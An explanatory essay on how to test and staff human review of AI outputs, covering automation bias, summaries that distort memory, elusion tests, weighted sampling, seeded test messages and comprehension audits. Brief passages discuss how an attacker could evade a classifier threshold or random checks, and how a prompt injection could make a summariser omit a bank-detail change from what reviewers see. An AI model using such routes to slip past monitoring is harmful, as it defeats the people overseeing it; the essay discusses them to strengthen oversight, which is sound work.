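Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors reviewers have to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the reviewers about automation bias. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. The alternative is an experiment in which reviewers work with the system for a set time and the auditor counts how many faulty outputs they detect and correct. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise and money,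 and the result may not apply to a different job or to the next version of the system.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, users of most larger platforms can appeal when the platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform can't decide the appeal by automated means alone. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong.

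Reviewers have a reason to look closely at an appeal, because somebody has already said the decision was wrong. But people can only appeal decisions they know about. A customer at the message desk whose plea for help ends up in the cleared pile doesn't know there is a decision to appeal, so an error rate based on successful appeals wouldn't include her case.

### Can a duty to review make things worse?

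In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such policies ask of them. He argues that requiring it anyway can legitimise a bad tool, because an agency can adopt the tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Before an agency starts using a tool, Green wants it to produce evidence that people can oversee that tool.

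In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Whether weak review does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a tool makes 100 serious errors a year and reviewers catch half. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, review prevents 50 errors. If it would have rejected the tool as too risky, the promise of review has led to the 50 errors that reviewers miss. Green's argument applies to the second case, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which case they are looking at.

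The evidence on oversight is also less bleak than his conclusion suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases where operators did find a machine's errors. It also describes a way of dividing the work that has improved accuracy on some tasks. The classifier gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the label if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. People then spend their time on the uncertain cases, but nobody checks for errors when the set contains a single label.

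Sterz and colleagues list four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce risk:

- **Power:** the reviewer can change the outcome.
- **Knowledge:** the reviewer knows enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer can stay attentive and carry out a decision.
- **Intention:** the reviewer wants to prevent the harm.

The principal at Kenwood High School could decide whether to call the police, and presumably wanted to protect her students, but she didn't know the alert had been cancelled because she hadn't noticed the message. Similarly, a caseworker who receives only the summary "Customer gives new address and requests form" may be conscientious and free to telephone anyone, but nothing in the summary gives her a reason to.

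### Automation bias

Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition of automation bias, in which people use a machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of mistake. People may act on a wrong output even though better evidence is available, as when a caseworker reads "Customer has spoken to her doctor" and puts off a call without opening the message. They may also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An omission from a summary causes this second kind of mistake, which is harder to avoid because the reader has no false statement to doubt.

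In a small experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 practising doctors answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of these faulty drafts without editing them.

The share of errors that doctors missed must be at least that high, since a doctor could also reword a sentence and leave the mistake in. But the figures are rough because they come from only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts. Doctors might also read more carefully when a real patient will receive the answer, or less carefully at the end of a long clinic.

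Reviewers also sometimes overrule outputs that were right, which Sterz and colleagues note can happen when people trust a system too little or themselves too much. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct output. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat catching errors as less demanding than what they call synergy, where the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. This requires people to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.

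### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on luggage X-rays. They kept the task the same but varied how many pictures contained a tool.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
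|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Someone who has just looked at 80 pictures without finding anything expects the next one to be empty too. They tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting that a picture contains a tool.

Professionals also seem to miss more when what they're looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may have made them look harder, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

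These experiments used images, and a plainly worded cry for help is probably harder to overlook than a faint shadow on a scan. But serious cases are also rare at the message desk, where staff open 2,093 flagged messages a day and only about one in 22 is serious. If staff misjudged 20% of the serious ones, a rate between Wolfe's figures for 10% and 1% prevalence, they would wrongly dismiss 19 people in danger every day, compared with the five the classifier misses.

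The effect also reduces the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a summariser makes a serious error in 10% of its summaries and reviewers miss 16% of those errors, so 1.6% of summaries reach the reader with a serious error. If a new version cuts the error rate to 1% but reviewers now miss 30% of the errors, that figure falls to 0.3%. The improvement is worth having, but the rate of serious errors reaching the reader falls only about fivefold, even though the tool's own error rate falls tenfold.

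### A wrong summary can change what people remember

Some reviewers have no original to consult and must check a summary against their memory. Someone who attended a meeting may check AI-written minutes this way, as may a police officer reviewing a report that software drafted from body-camera audio. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how a wrong summary affects that memory.

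They first measured how often such summaries are wrong. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian, who then gets up. The clips were almost identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both since superseded, each summarised each clip five times. The researchers asked for at least 300 words of neutral fact, without speculation.

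All 20 summaries contained errors, between seven and 21 each, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). On average they omitted 51.6% of the details that the researchers considered central, and 19 of the 20 left out the collision. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* gives separate results for the two models:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
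| Central details omitted, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 30% | 100% |
| Summaries with something invented | 70% | 50% |

Each column covers only ten summaries, so the difference in the last row, seven against five, is weak evidence about which model invents more. The difference in critical inaccuracies, three against ten, is harder to attribute to chance. The test used two short cartoons and one set of instructions, so none of these figures is a general error rate for video summaries. They do show that a model can write a fluent 300-word summary of an accident without mentioning that the accident happened.

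For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited people online and analysed answers from 328 of them. Each person watched one of the clips and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a 21-sentence summary one sentence at a time. The summary named the right road sign for half of them and the wrong one for the other half. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip.

After an accurate summary, 83.6% of people chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. Nearly everyone (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the clip took place by day or night, so they hadn't forgotten the whole clip.

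TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* overstates the effect when it concludes that the misleading text implanted a false memory in more than half of its readers. Even after an accurate summary, 16.4% chose the wrong sign, so some people were probably guessing. The gap between the two groups, about 39 percentage points, is a better estimate of how many people's answers depended on which summary they had read. Some of those people may never have noticed the sign and only learned about it from the summary. That is equally bad for a reviewer, because a person who takes a detail from the summary can't use memory to check it.

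The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of the people told it was an AI and 43.4% of the people told it was a transcriber answered correctly. The difference wasn't significant. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as "zero cognitive defense". But if the groups were of equal size, each had only about 80 people, and the data are compatible with a benefit of up to 18 percentage points. The label didn't solve the problem, but it may have helped a little. Trust in AI and experience with it made no detectable difference either. These results are discouraging for a law that calls for reviewers to remain aware of their own bias, because participants who were told that an AI had written the summary were still misled by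 it.

Experiments from 1978 found the same weakness, according to SmarterArticles. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident and gave some of them false information about the sign. Those people also did worse on later tests, especially when they got the false information just before the test. Many more people now read a machine's account of something they saw themselves.

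Two features of the new experiment limit what we can conclude from it about reviewers. The researchers edited the misleading summaries to include the wrong road sign, so they tested one plausible error rather than errors the models had made unprompted. Participants also couldn't watch the video again. A reviewer who can is in a much better position, but only if something prompts them to do it. A wrong road sign gives them no reason to, though an absurd error might. TecnoAndroid mentions a case where the software picked up the sound of a Disney film in the background and produced a police report stating that an officer had turned into a frog.

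### Security analysts with the records in front of them

Human review seems to work better when skilled reviewers can check the original. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), with 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents, such as phishing and malware infections. When an investigation ends, an analyst normally writes a short summary for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old, write summaries of the same incidents from the investigation records.

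Fifteen analysts first read the records and then chose between the human summary and the AI one, without being told which was which. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 61% of the time. In 35% of comparisons they complained that the AI summary omitted important details, and in 42% that it was inaccurate. One summary contained a false claim that the company was working with a manufacturer. Another gave an incident's codename as the name of the malware.

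The human summaries had gaps too, and analysts credited the AI summary with being more complete in 41% of comparisons. But they found factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries, so the human writers' mistakes were mostly omissions, while the model also made things up. One analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a colleague had written.

In the next stage, analysts edited 75 AI drafts until they were satisfied. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 11%, and rated the rest equal.

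This is good evidence that an expert editing a draft can produce a better summary than an expert working alone. But the comparison favours the edited drafts, because analysts wrote the original summaries during their daily work and edited the drafts in an experiment. It also doesn't measure how many errors got through, because the researchers hadn't planted any and nobody knew the true number. An error that both the editor and the judge missed would count as a success. That may be why the results look so much better than those for the doctors, whose drafts contained known mistakes.

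Checking also took up most of the time the drafts might have saved. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Several said that hunting for false statements was tiring. They rated editing as easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%, and one said a draft with invented facts took longer to fix than to replace. However, the analysts had to read up on incidents they hadn't investigated, so people checking summaries of their own cases might be quicker.

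### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

One of Google's analysts valued writing summaries because it required stepping back and checking that the investigation had followed every lead. Someone who only edits drafts gets less of that practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar but more general argument about AI agents, which it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer".

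An agent produces plans, explanations and requests for permission faster than a person can study them, so the person gets used to approving them and begins to do so without much thought. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person's skills sharp, and the person loses track of what it is doing. This leaves the person badly prepared when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less ready to take over as their machines become more capable.

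Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including whether they approve of the result. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, which make careless approval even more likely.

The evidence for the argument is mostly indirect. The paper cites research on people who lose skills after relying on automation, and a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was right because it passed its tests. It also cites programmers' complaints of boredom, and brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from supervising an agent. A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same people catch before and after several months of oversight.

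The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. This is a reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will help. The paper partly accepts this, but points out that a tired person won't read them closely and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary. The paper questions this because that training may depend on the judgement of the same tired overseers.

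Even if the argument is right, total harm won't necessarily rise. In the earlier summariser example, reviewers became almost twice as likely to miss an error, but readers still received far fewer errors because the tool made so few. The danger is greatest where the remaining errors are the serious ones, or where an attacker causes errors on purpose and so keeps them from becoming rare.

### When reviewers do better

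Reviewers should see the source, and ideally form their own view of it, before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record a decision first, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before they have one of their own. The record also makes it possible to check later how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer. This is less practical for summaries, since a person who has read the whole source no longer needs one. It is more practical for classifiers. The desk's staff have to open every flagged message anyway, so the software could hide the score and the summary until they have judged the message for themselves.

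Reviewers also need enough time. Google's analysts spent a median of 3 minutes 23 seconds reading an incident and comparing two summaries of it. At that pace, the desk would need about 118 hours a day to examine 2,093 flagged messages, or 15 people working eight hours each. Messages are shorter than incident records, so the real figure would be lower. But if an office gives the job to three people, they have about 40 seconds per message, even if its policy calls for careful review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs that attention is slipping, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also recommend breaks and moving people between tasks, which don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Managers may use the monitoring data to judge staff, who then learn to leave each item open longer without reading it.

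Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. They were less likely to follow bad advice and less likely to miss what the aid didn't mention. An office that counts only how many items a reviewer closes makes its staff accountable for speed instead. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

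Someone must also know that checking the tool's output is their job. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity by named people with the training and authority to do it. In Baltimore County, the safety staff were responsible for judging the alert about Taki Allen, but nothing stopped the principal from acting on it too.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. The AI Act seeks this benefit by requiring two people to verify certain biometric matches separately. The gain shrinks if the second person knows that a colleague has already approved the item, or if the same well-written summary misleads them both. Caseworkers who read "Customer gives new address and requests form" will all close the case, however many of them review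 it. To get an independent judgement, the office has to give the second caseworker the customer's original message.

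## How much should people check, and which items?

The message desk's staff can open 2,500 messages a day, and flagged messages already take up 2,093 of those. That leaves about 400 checks a day for the 97,907 cleared messages, the summaries and the staff's own decisions. Using them all for random reading would find very little. The desk will do better if it reads every request that could cause serious harm, concentrates on where errors are most likely, plants some test messages, and keeps a few checks that nobody can predict.

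### Looking in the cleared pile

Staff who read every flagged message learn how many flags were right, but not how many serious messages the classifier missed. If the number of serious messages among the flags fell from 95 to 50, they couldn't tell whether fewer people were in danger or the classifier was missing more of their messages. Someone has to read some unflagged messages to find out.

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, often using software or search terms to pick them out of hundreds of thousands. Lawyers check for missed documents with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents that weren't selected. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the total number of unselected documents gives an estimate of how many relevant ones were missed.

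FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* reproduces a July 2023 order from an Illinois patent case in which the two sides disagreed about such a test. Deal Genius had 590,706 documents left over after its searches. It read 2,397 of them at random and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Even that low rate implies about 490 missed documents, far more than the 54 Deal Genius had handed over in that round. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two relevant documents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780.

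O2COOL then proposed another search term, which turned up 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Philip Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle such disputes, thought this cast doubt on the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that a further search had found. The order was sensible, but the test hadn't failed. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had about an 89% chance of containing none of the 28. A random sample estimates how many items the tool missed, but a targeted search is a much better way to find them.

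People can easily mistake a low elusion rate for high recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with a million documents, a tenth of them relevant, where an elusion rate of 5% corresponds to recall of only 55%. At the message desk, a classifier that flagged nothing would have zero recall but an elusion rate of 0.1%, because only one message in a thousand is serious.

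The test also assumes that the reviewers' decisions are correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented collection of 5 million documents to show how much this can matter. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software has set aside the other 4 million unread. A sample from the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

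Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But he also cites a June 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave examined a real review. An elusion sample implied 100% recall, while an expert's blind reading of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Some courts now insist on the broader sample. In April 2025 a judge in New Jersey ordered Express Scripts to draw its sample from all the documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). At the message desk, a second person should therefore reread some of the flagged messages that staff dismissed.

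### What a clean sample proves

If staff read 300 cleared messages at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among cleared messages is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, under which a random sample of n items with no errors puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n, and setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that none of their trial patients had. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, recommend it for elusion tests, where 300 clean documents show that the elusion rate is probably below 1%.

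At the desk, 1% of the cleared pile is about 980 messages, so the clean sample is consistent with up to 980 misses, although the desk receives only 100 serious messages a day. A classifier that flagged nothing would pass this test about 74% of the time. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 98 misses, but the classifier could still be missing nearly every serious message.

To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five real misses, staff would have to read a share f of the pile such that

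(1 − f)^5 = 0.05

This gives f = 45%, or about 44,000 messages a day. Spreading the checks over time doesn't help much, because at 300 random messages a day, the desk would need about 195 days to have a 95% chance of finding its first miss.

Random reading also intrudes on people who have done nothing to attract attention. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and the number of conversations as reasons for not having people read unflagged ones at Anthropic.

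Small random samples work much better when errors are common. If a summariser leaves out something serious in 10% of its summaries, comparing 30 of them with the originals has a 96% chance of exposing at least one such omission. The amount of checking needed therefore depends on how rare the error is. The total number of summaries hardly matters unless staff check a large share of them.

### Reading more where errors are likely

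A classifier's misses tend to cluster, often just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the cleared messages have scores in that range and contain three of the five misses. Staff who read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 95,907 have about an 88% chance of opening at least one miss. If they read 2,000 at random from all the cleared messages, the chance is 10%.

The results then need reweighting, because staff read a larger share of the messages near the threshold than of the rest. Each miss they find counts as 1 divided by the chance that they would have read that message. A miss near the threshold, where they read half the messages, counts as two, while a miss from the larger group counts as about 96. If staff find two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate for the whole pile is four. Without the weights, two misses in the 2,000 messages read would give an estimate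 of 98.

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off on a given day. On about one day in 50, staff will find a miss in the larger group, and the estimate will jump by 96, so the desk should average its results over weeks before drawing conclusions.

Pinterest runs a system like this every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break a rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. The score only affects which posts the system examines, and doesn't count as evidence that a post broke the rule. The system also adds a small constant to every score, so that even a post that looks safe has some chance of selection. Without the constant,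 reweighting couldn't correct for posts that had no chance of selection.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing comments into bands by classifier score and having people label a random sample from each. A poor classifier makes the resulting estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on notes of a central bank's conversations with firms, looking for paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of choosing at random from the whole set, reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

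Checking equal numbers from every band can also make an estimate worse. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted a model's answers to exam questions into bands by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each band, and 2.46 with numbers in proportion to each band's size. This probably differs from the central bank's result because the bank needed more examples of an uncommon category, while Choi and colleagues wanted overall accuracy. Most of their answers were in a few large bands, which equal allocation sampled too lightly.

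Checking only the items a model is unsure about would be a mistake in either case, because a model can be confident and wrong. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. Even the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by about 10 points. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by taking some items from every score band but favouring the items most likely to be errors within each.

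The choice of what to check should depend on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose one kind of message has a 1 in 50 chance of a wrong label that wastes an hour, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong label that wastes 100 hours of a customer's time. Checking the second kind prevents five times as much harm per message. An office can multiply likelihood by harm for each kind of item and start with the highest results. The estimates will be crude, but ignoring harm would treat every error as equally bad.

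### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label all 100,000 messages for less than people would charge to label a few hundred. Its labels contain errors, but a small human sample can measure those errors and correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming anything about how good the model is. For an average or a share, the estimate is

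(average machine label over the large set) − (average of machine label minus human label over the small set)

Suppose the desk wants to know what share of customers mention money worries. A model labels 100,000 messages and finds money worries in 12%. Staff and the model both label another 500, chosen at random. The model wrongly flags 15 of these and misses 5, so it overcounts by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 10%.

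The combined estimate's 95% confidence interval is about ±1.8 points. The human labels alone would give ±2.6 points, and staff would have to label about 1,100 messages to match the combined estimate without the model. Combining the two requires fewer labels because the model's errors vary less than the answers themselves. A model that often erred in both directions would not reduce the labeling needed, even if its errors cancelled out on average.

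In the researchers' tests on real data, the reduction in human labels ranged from modest to large. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels instead of 449. A test of how strongly certain yeast genes are expressed took 764 instead of 900. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much the estimate relies on the machine labels, so a poor model does little harm. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), for any fixed degree of reliance, the estimate is correct on average even if the machine labels are biased.

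The method is much less useful for the desk's five misses. If a second model finds nothing wrong in the cleared pile and staff who read 500 of the messages agree, the usual formula gives an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. The rule of three is better here because it allows for an error rate of up to 0.6%, or almost 590 messages.

A second model could still help the desk find misses, even if most of the messages it picked out were harmless. If it wrongly picked out 0.1% of the cleared pile, staff would have about 100 messages to read, and might find messages from one or two of the five people in danger among them. It would find fewer if it tended to miss the same messages as the classifier.

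A judge model can also look better than it is. Choi and colleagues studied a related method, in which people measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers and use those rates to correct its verdicts. This saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on one benchmark, and in none on the other. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but approving every answer would have worked almost as well, since about 81% were correct. Measuring Claude's error rates precisely enough would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

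Managers also should not stop checking as soon as the results look good. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A manager who looks at the results every morning and stops on the first reassuring day will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the checking stops, and an adaptive rule for choosing which machine labels most need a human check. An office without a statistician can set the sample size beforehand and keep to it.

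### Checks that an attacker can't predict

If staff read a random 2% of items and an attacker sends one bad item, the chance that they open it is 2%. If he sends 50, the chance that they open at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. That is also the chance of catching him if they recognise every bad item they read. If they recognise only 70% of them, it falls to about 51%.

Random checks are therefore reasonably good at exposing a campaign but nearly useless against a single carefully written message. The 64% understates their value, because staff who recognise one bad item can search the cleared items for the same wording, as O2COOL did with its extra search term.

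The checks have to be unpredictable. If staff open every fiftieth message, or check only on Mondays, someone who learns the pattern can avoid it. Reading only the messages near the threshold is also predictable, since an attacker can rewrite his message until it scores much lower. If staff also check a few of the lowest-scoring messages, no score guarantees that his message will go unread. Software should pick these messages at random after they arrive, so that neither the sender nor the staff can know the choice in advance.

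Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, which they first developed for arms control. In a simple version, a cheat gains G if nobody checks him and loses L if somebody does. With a chance p of a check, cheating pays on average as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × L

so the office can deter him by making p greater than G ÷ (G + L). A claimant who could gain $1,000 by lying, but would lose $9,000 in benefits if caught, should stop when the chance of a check exceeds 10%. A stranger who would lose only a fake account worth $10 has reason to continue until it exceeds 99%. Random checks deter people with something to lose. Against everyone else, the office has to make accounts harder to open or block the harmful action itself.

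In the same model, a long run of clean checks isn't a reason to stop checking. If staff checked everything, nobody would cheat and the checks would look like a waste of money, but if staff then stopped, cheating would become worthwhile again. The stable solution is to keep checking at random, just often enough to make cheating unattractive, and to accept that most checks will find nothing.

### Planting known cases

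A seeded test avoids the main problem with rare errors, because the office creates the cases it is looking for. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the software displays a message that it was a test. If the screener doesn't, the software records a miss and notifies them.

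The desk could write 60 messages from imaginary customers in danger and send them through the classifier with the day's real ones. If the classifier flags 54 of them, its recall on these messages is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. Staff would have to open about 60,000 randomly chosen messages to find 60 real serious ones. The planted messages also test the staff, since the desk can count how many of the 54 they dismiss.

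The result applies only to the kinds of messages the office thought to write. If a manager writes all 60 in plain English and uses the word "danger" in each, the classifier may find every one and still miss a message from a woman who says she hasn't eaten since Tuesday. Reworded versions of real misses make better seeds. They should cover all the languages that customers use and include short messages and jokes. A few should imitate attacks, such as a forged note that a customer has passed an identity check. The test can't measure how well the classifier catches problems that nobody has thought of, so it can't replace reading messages at random.

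Staff will soon learn to recognise seeds if they all come from accounts with no history. The office has to reveal each seed before somebody sends the police to a fictitious address, and has to keep seeds out of the classifier's training data. It should also remove them from the statistics, or the number of people in danger will appear to rise whenever it runs a test.

Seeds may also make staff more attentive, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. With 95 serious messages among 2,093 flags, about one flag in 22 is serious. Adding 100 planted messages would raise that to about one in 11. But each planted message takes time that could go to a real customer, so the desk can't use many.

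### Items that always need a person

For some decisions, sampling is the wrong approach because one error is too many. A check is worth making when

chance of error × harm × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the check

If a check costs $3, one item in 1,000 is wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, then checking pays when an error costs more than about $4,300. An error involving a change of bank details could easily cost a customer that much over a year.

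The 1 in 1,000 rate should be based on items of the same kind, not the whole pile, because an attacker concentrates on the most valuable items. If one in 100 bank-detail requests is fraudulent, checking a request is worthwhile when more than about $430 is at stake.

The office should pick these items by the action they would lead to rather than by how a model describes them. A rule that sends a message to a person when the summary mentions a bank account fails if an injected instruction makes the summariser leave the account out. A payment system doesn't depend on the summary if it holds every change of bank details until a caseworker has read the original message and confirmed the change.

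The list of high-stakes items also has to stay short. One person can read 100 requests in five hours at three minutes each, but reading 1,000 in the same time would leave 18 seconds for each.

### Comparing summaries with originals

To find omissions, a reviewer should read the original first and write down what a colleague would need to know before opening the summary.

Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic checked its summaries before relying on them to monitor Claude's use of computers. Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, which came from real customers and from the company's own attempts to misuse the system. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale. They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the use was harmful, though some of these had minor faults.

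These are good results, but Anthropic was assessing its own tool, and the model that wrote the summaries, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. The few flawed summaries also matter more when the system combines summaries, because a report on one user can draw on hundreds. If 2% are seriously incomplete, a report based on 200 will include about four of those, and a determined user might make sure that they leave out the exchange he wants to hide.

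The reports on whole accounts were harder to check because they drew broader conclusions about what a user was doing. If a report seemed to show a breach of the rules, the reviewer read the exchanges it cited and a random selection of the user's other exchanges. The cited exchanges show whether the accusation has a basis, but a random selection is also needed to tell whether the report represents the account fairly, since a model could cite the three worst exchanges and leave out thousands of harmless ones.

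This is a sound way to protect users from false accusations. It does less to find misuse missing from the report, because a reviewer who saw nothing suspicious there had no reason to open the exchanges. As with a classifier, the remedy is to read some of the exchanges behind reports that look clean. The office could choose these partly at random and partly from accounts that could do the most damage.

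### Testing whether people understand what they approve

All these checks compare a tool's output with the truth. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing how well staff understand the AI's work instead. They are concerned that AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and that the staff who approve it may no longer understand it.

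In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, study it without telling the team, and call a meeting at short notice. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display information, but not to answer the experts' questions. If nobody on the team can answer on an important point, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed this. A failure shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, because people who fear punishment are likely to hide what they don't know.

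Some audits should be random, so that the company can follow the trend. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing other projects to audit by warning signs, such as a large amount of new code with few comments from human reviewers.

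The proposal dates from October 2026, and no trial has yet tested whether the audits make systems safer. The audits would also need auditors as skilled as the teams they examine. The best evidence for the audits is the indirect finding that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the result.

An office that relies on summaries could try a small monthly check. Someone picks a decision at random, asks the manager who made it to explain the case without the summary, and compares the answer with the original documents. This would expose a manager who approves summaries without reading them. The comparison could also reveal omissions the manager didn't know about.

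### A schedule for the message desk

With 2,500 places a day, the desk could divide its work like this:

| What staff check | Items a day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged messages | 2,093 | Help people in danger |
| All changes of bank details and similar requests, in the original | 100 | Stop costly errors and fraud |
| Flagged messages that a colleague dismissed | 100 | Find the staff's own mistakes |
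| Cleared messages just below the threshold | 100 | Find the classifier's likeliest misses |
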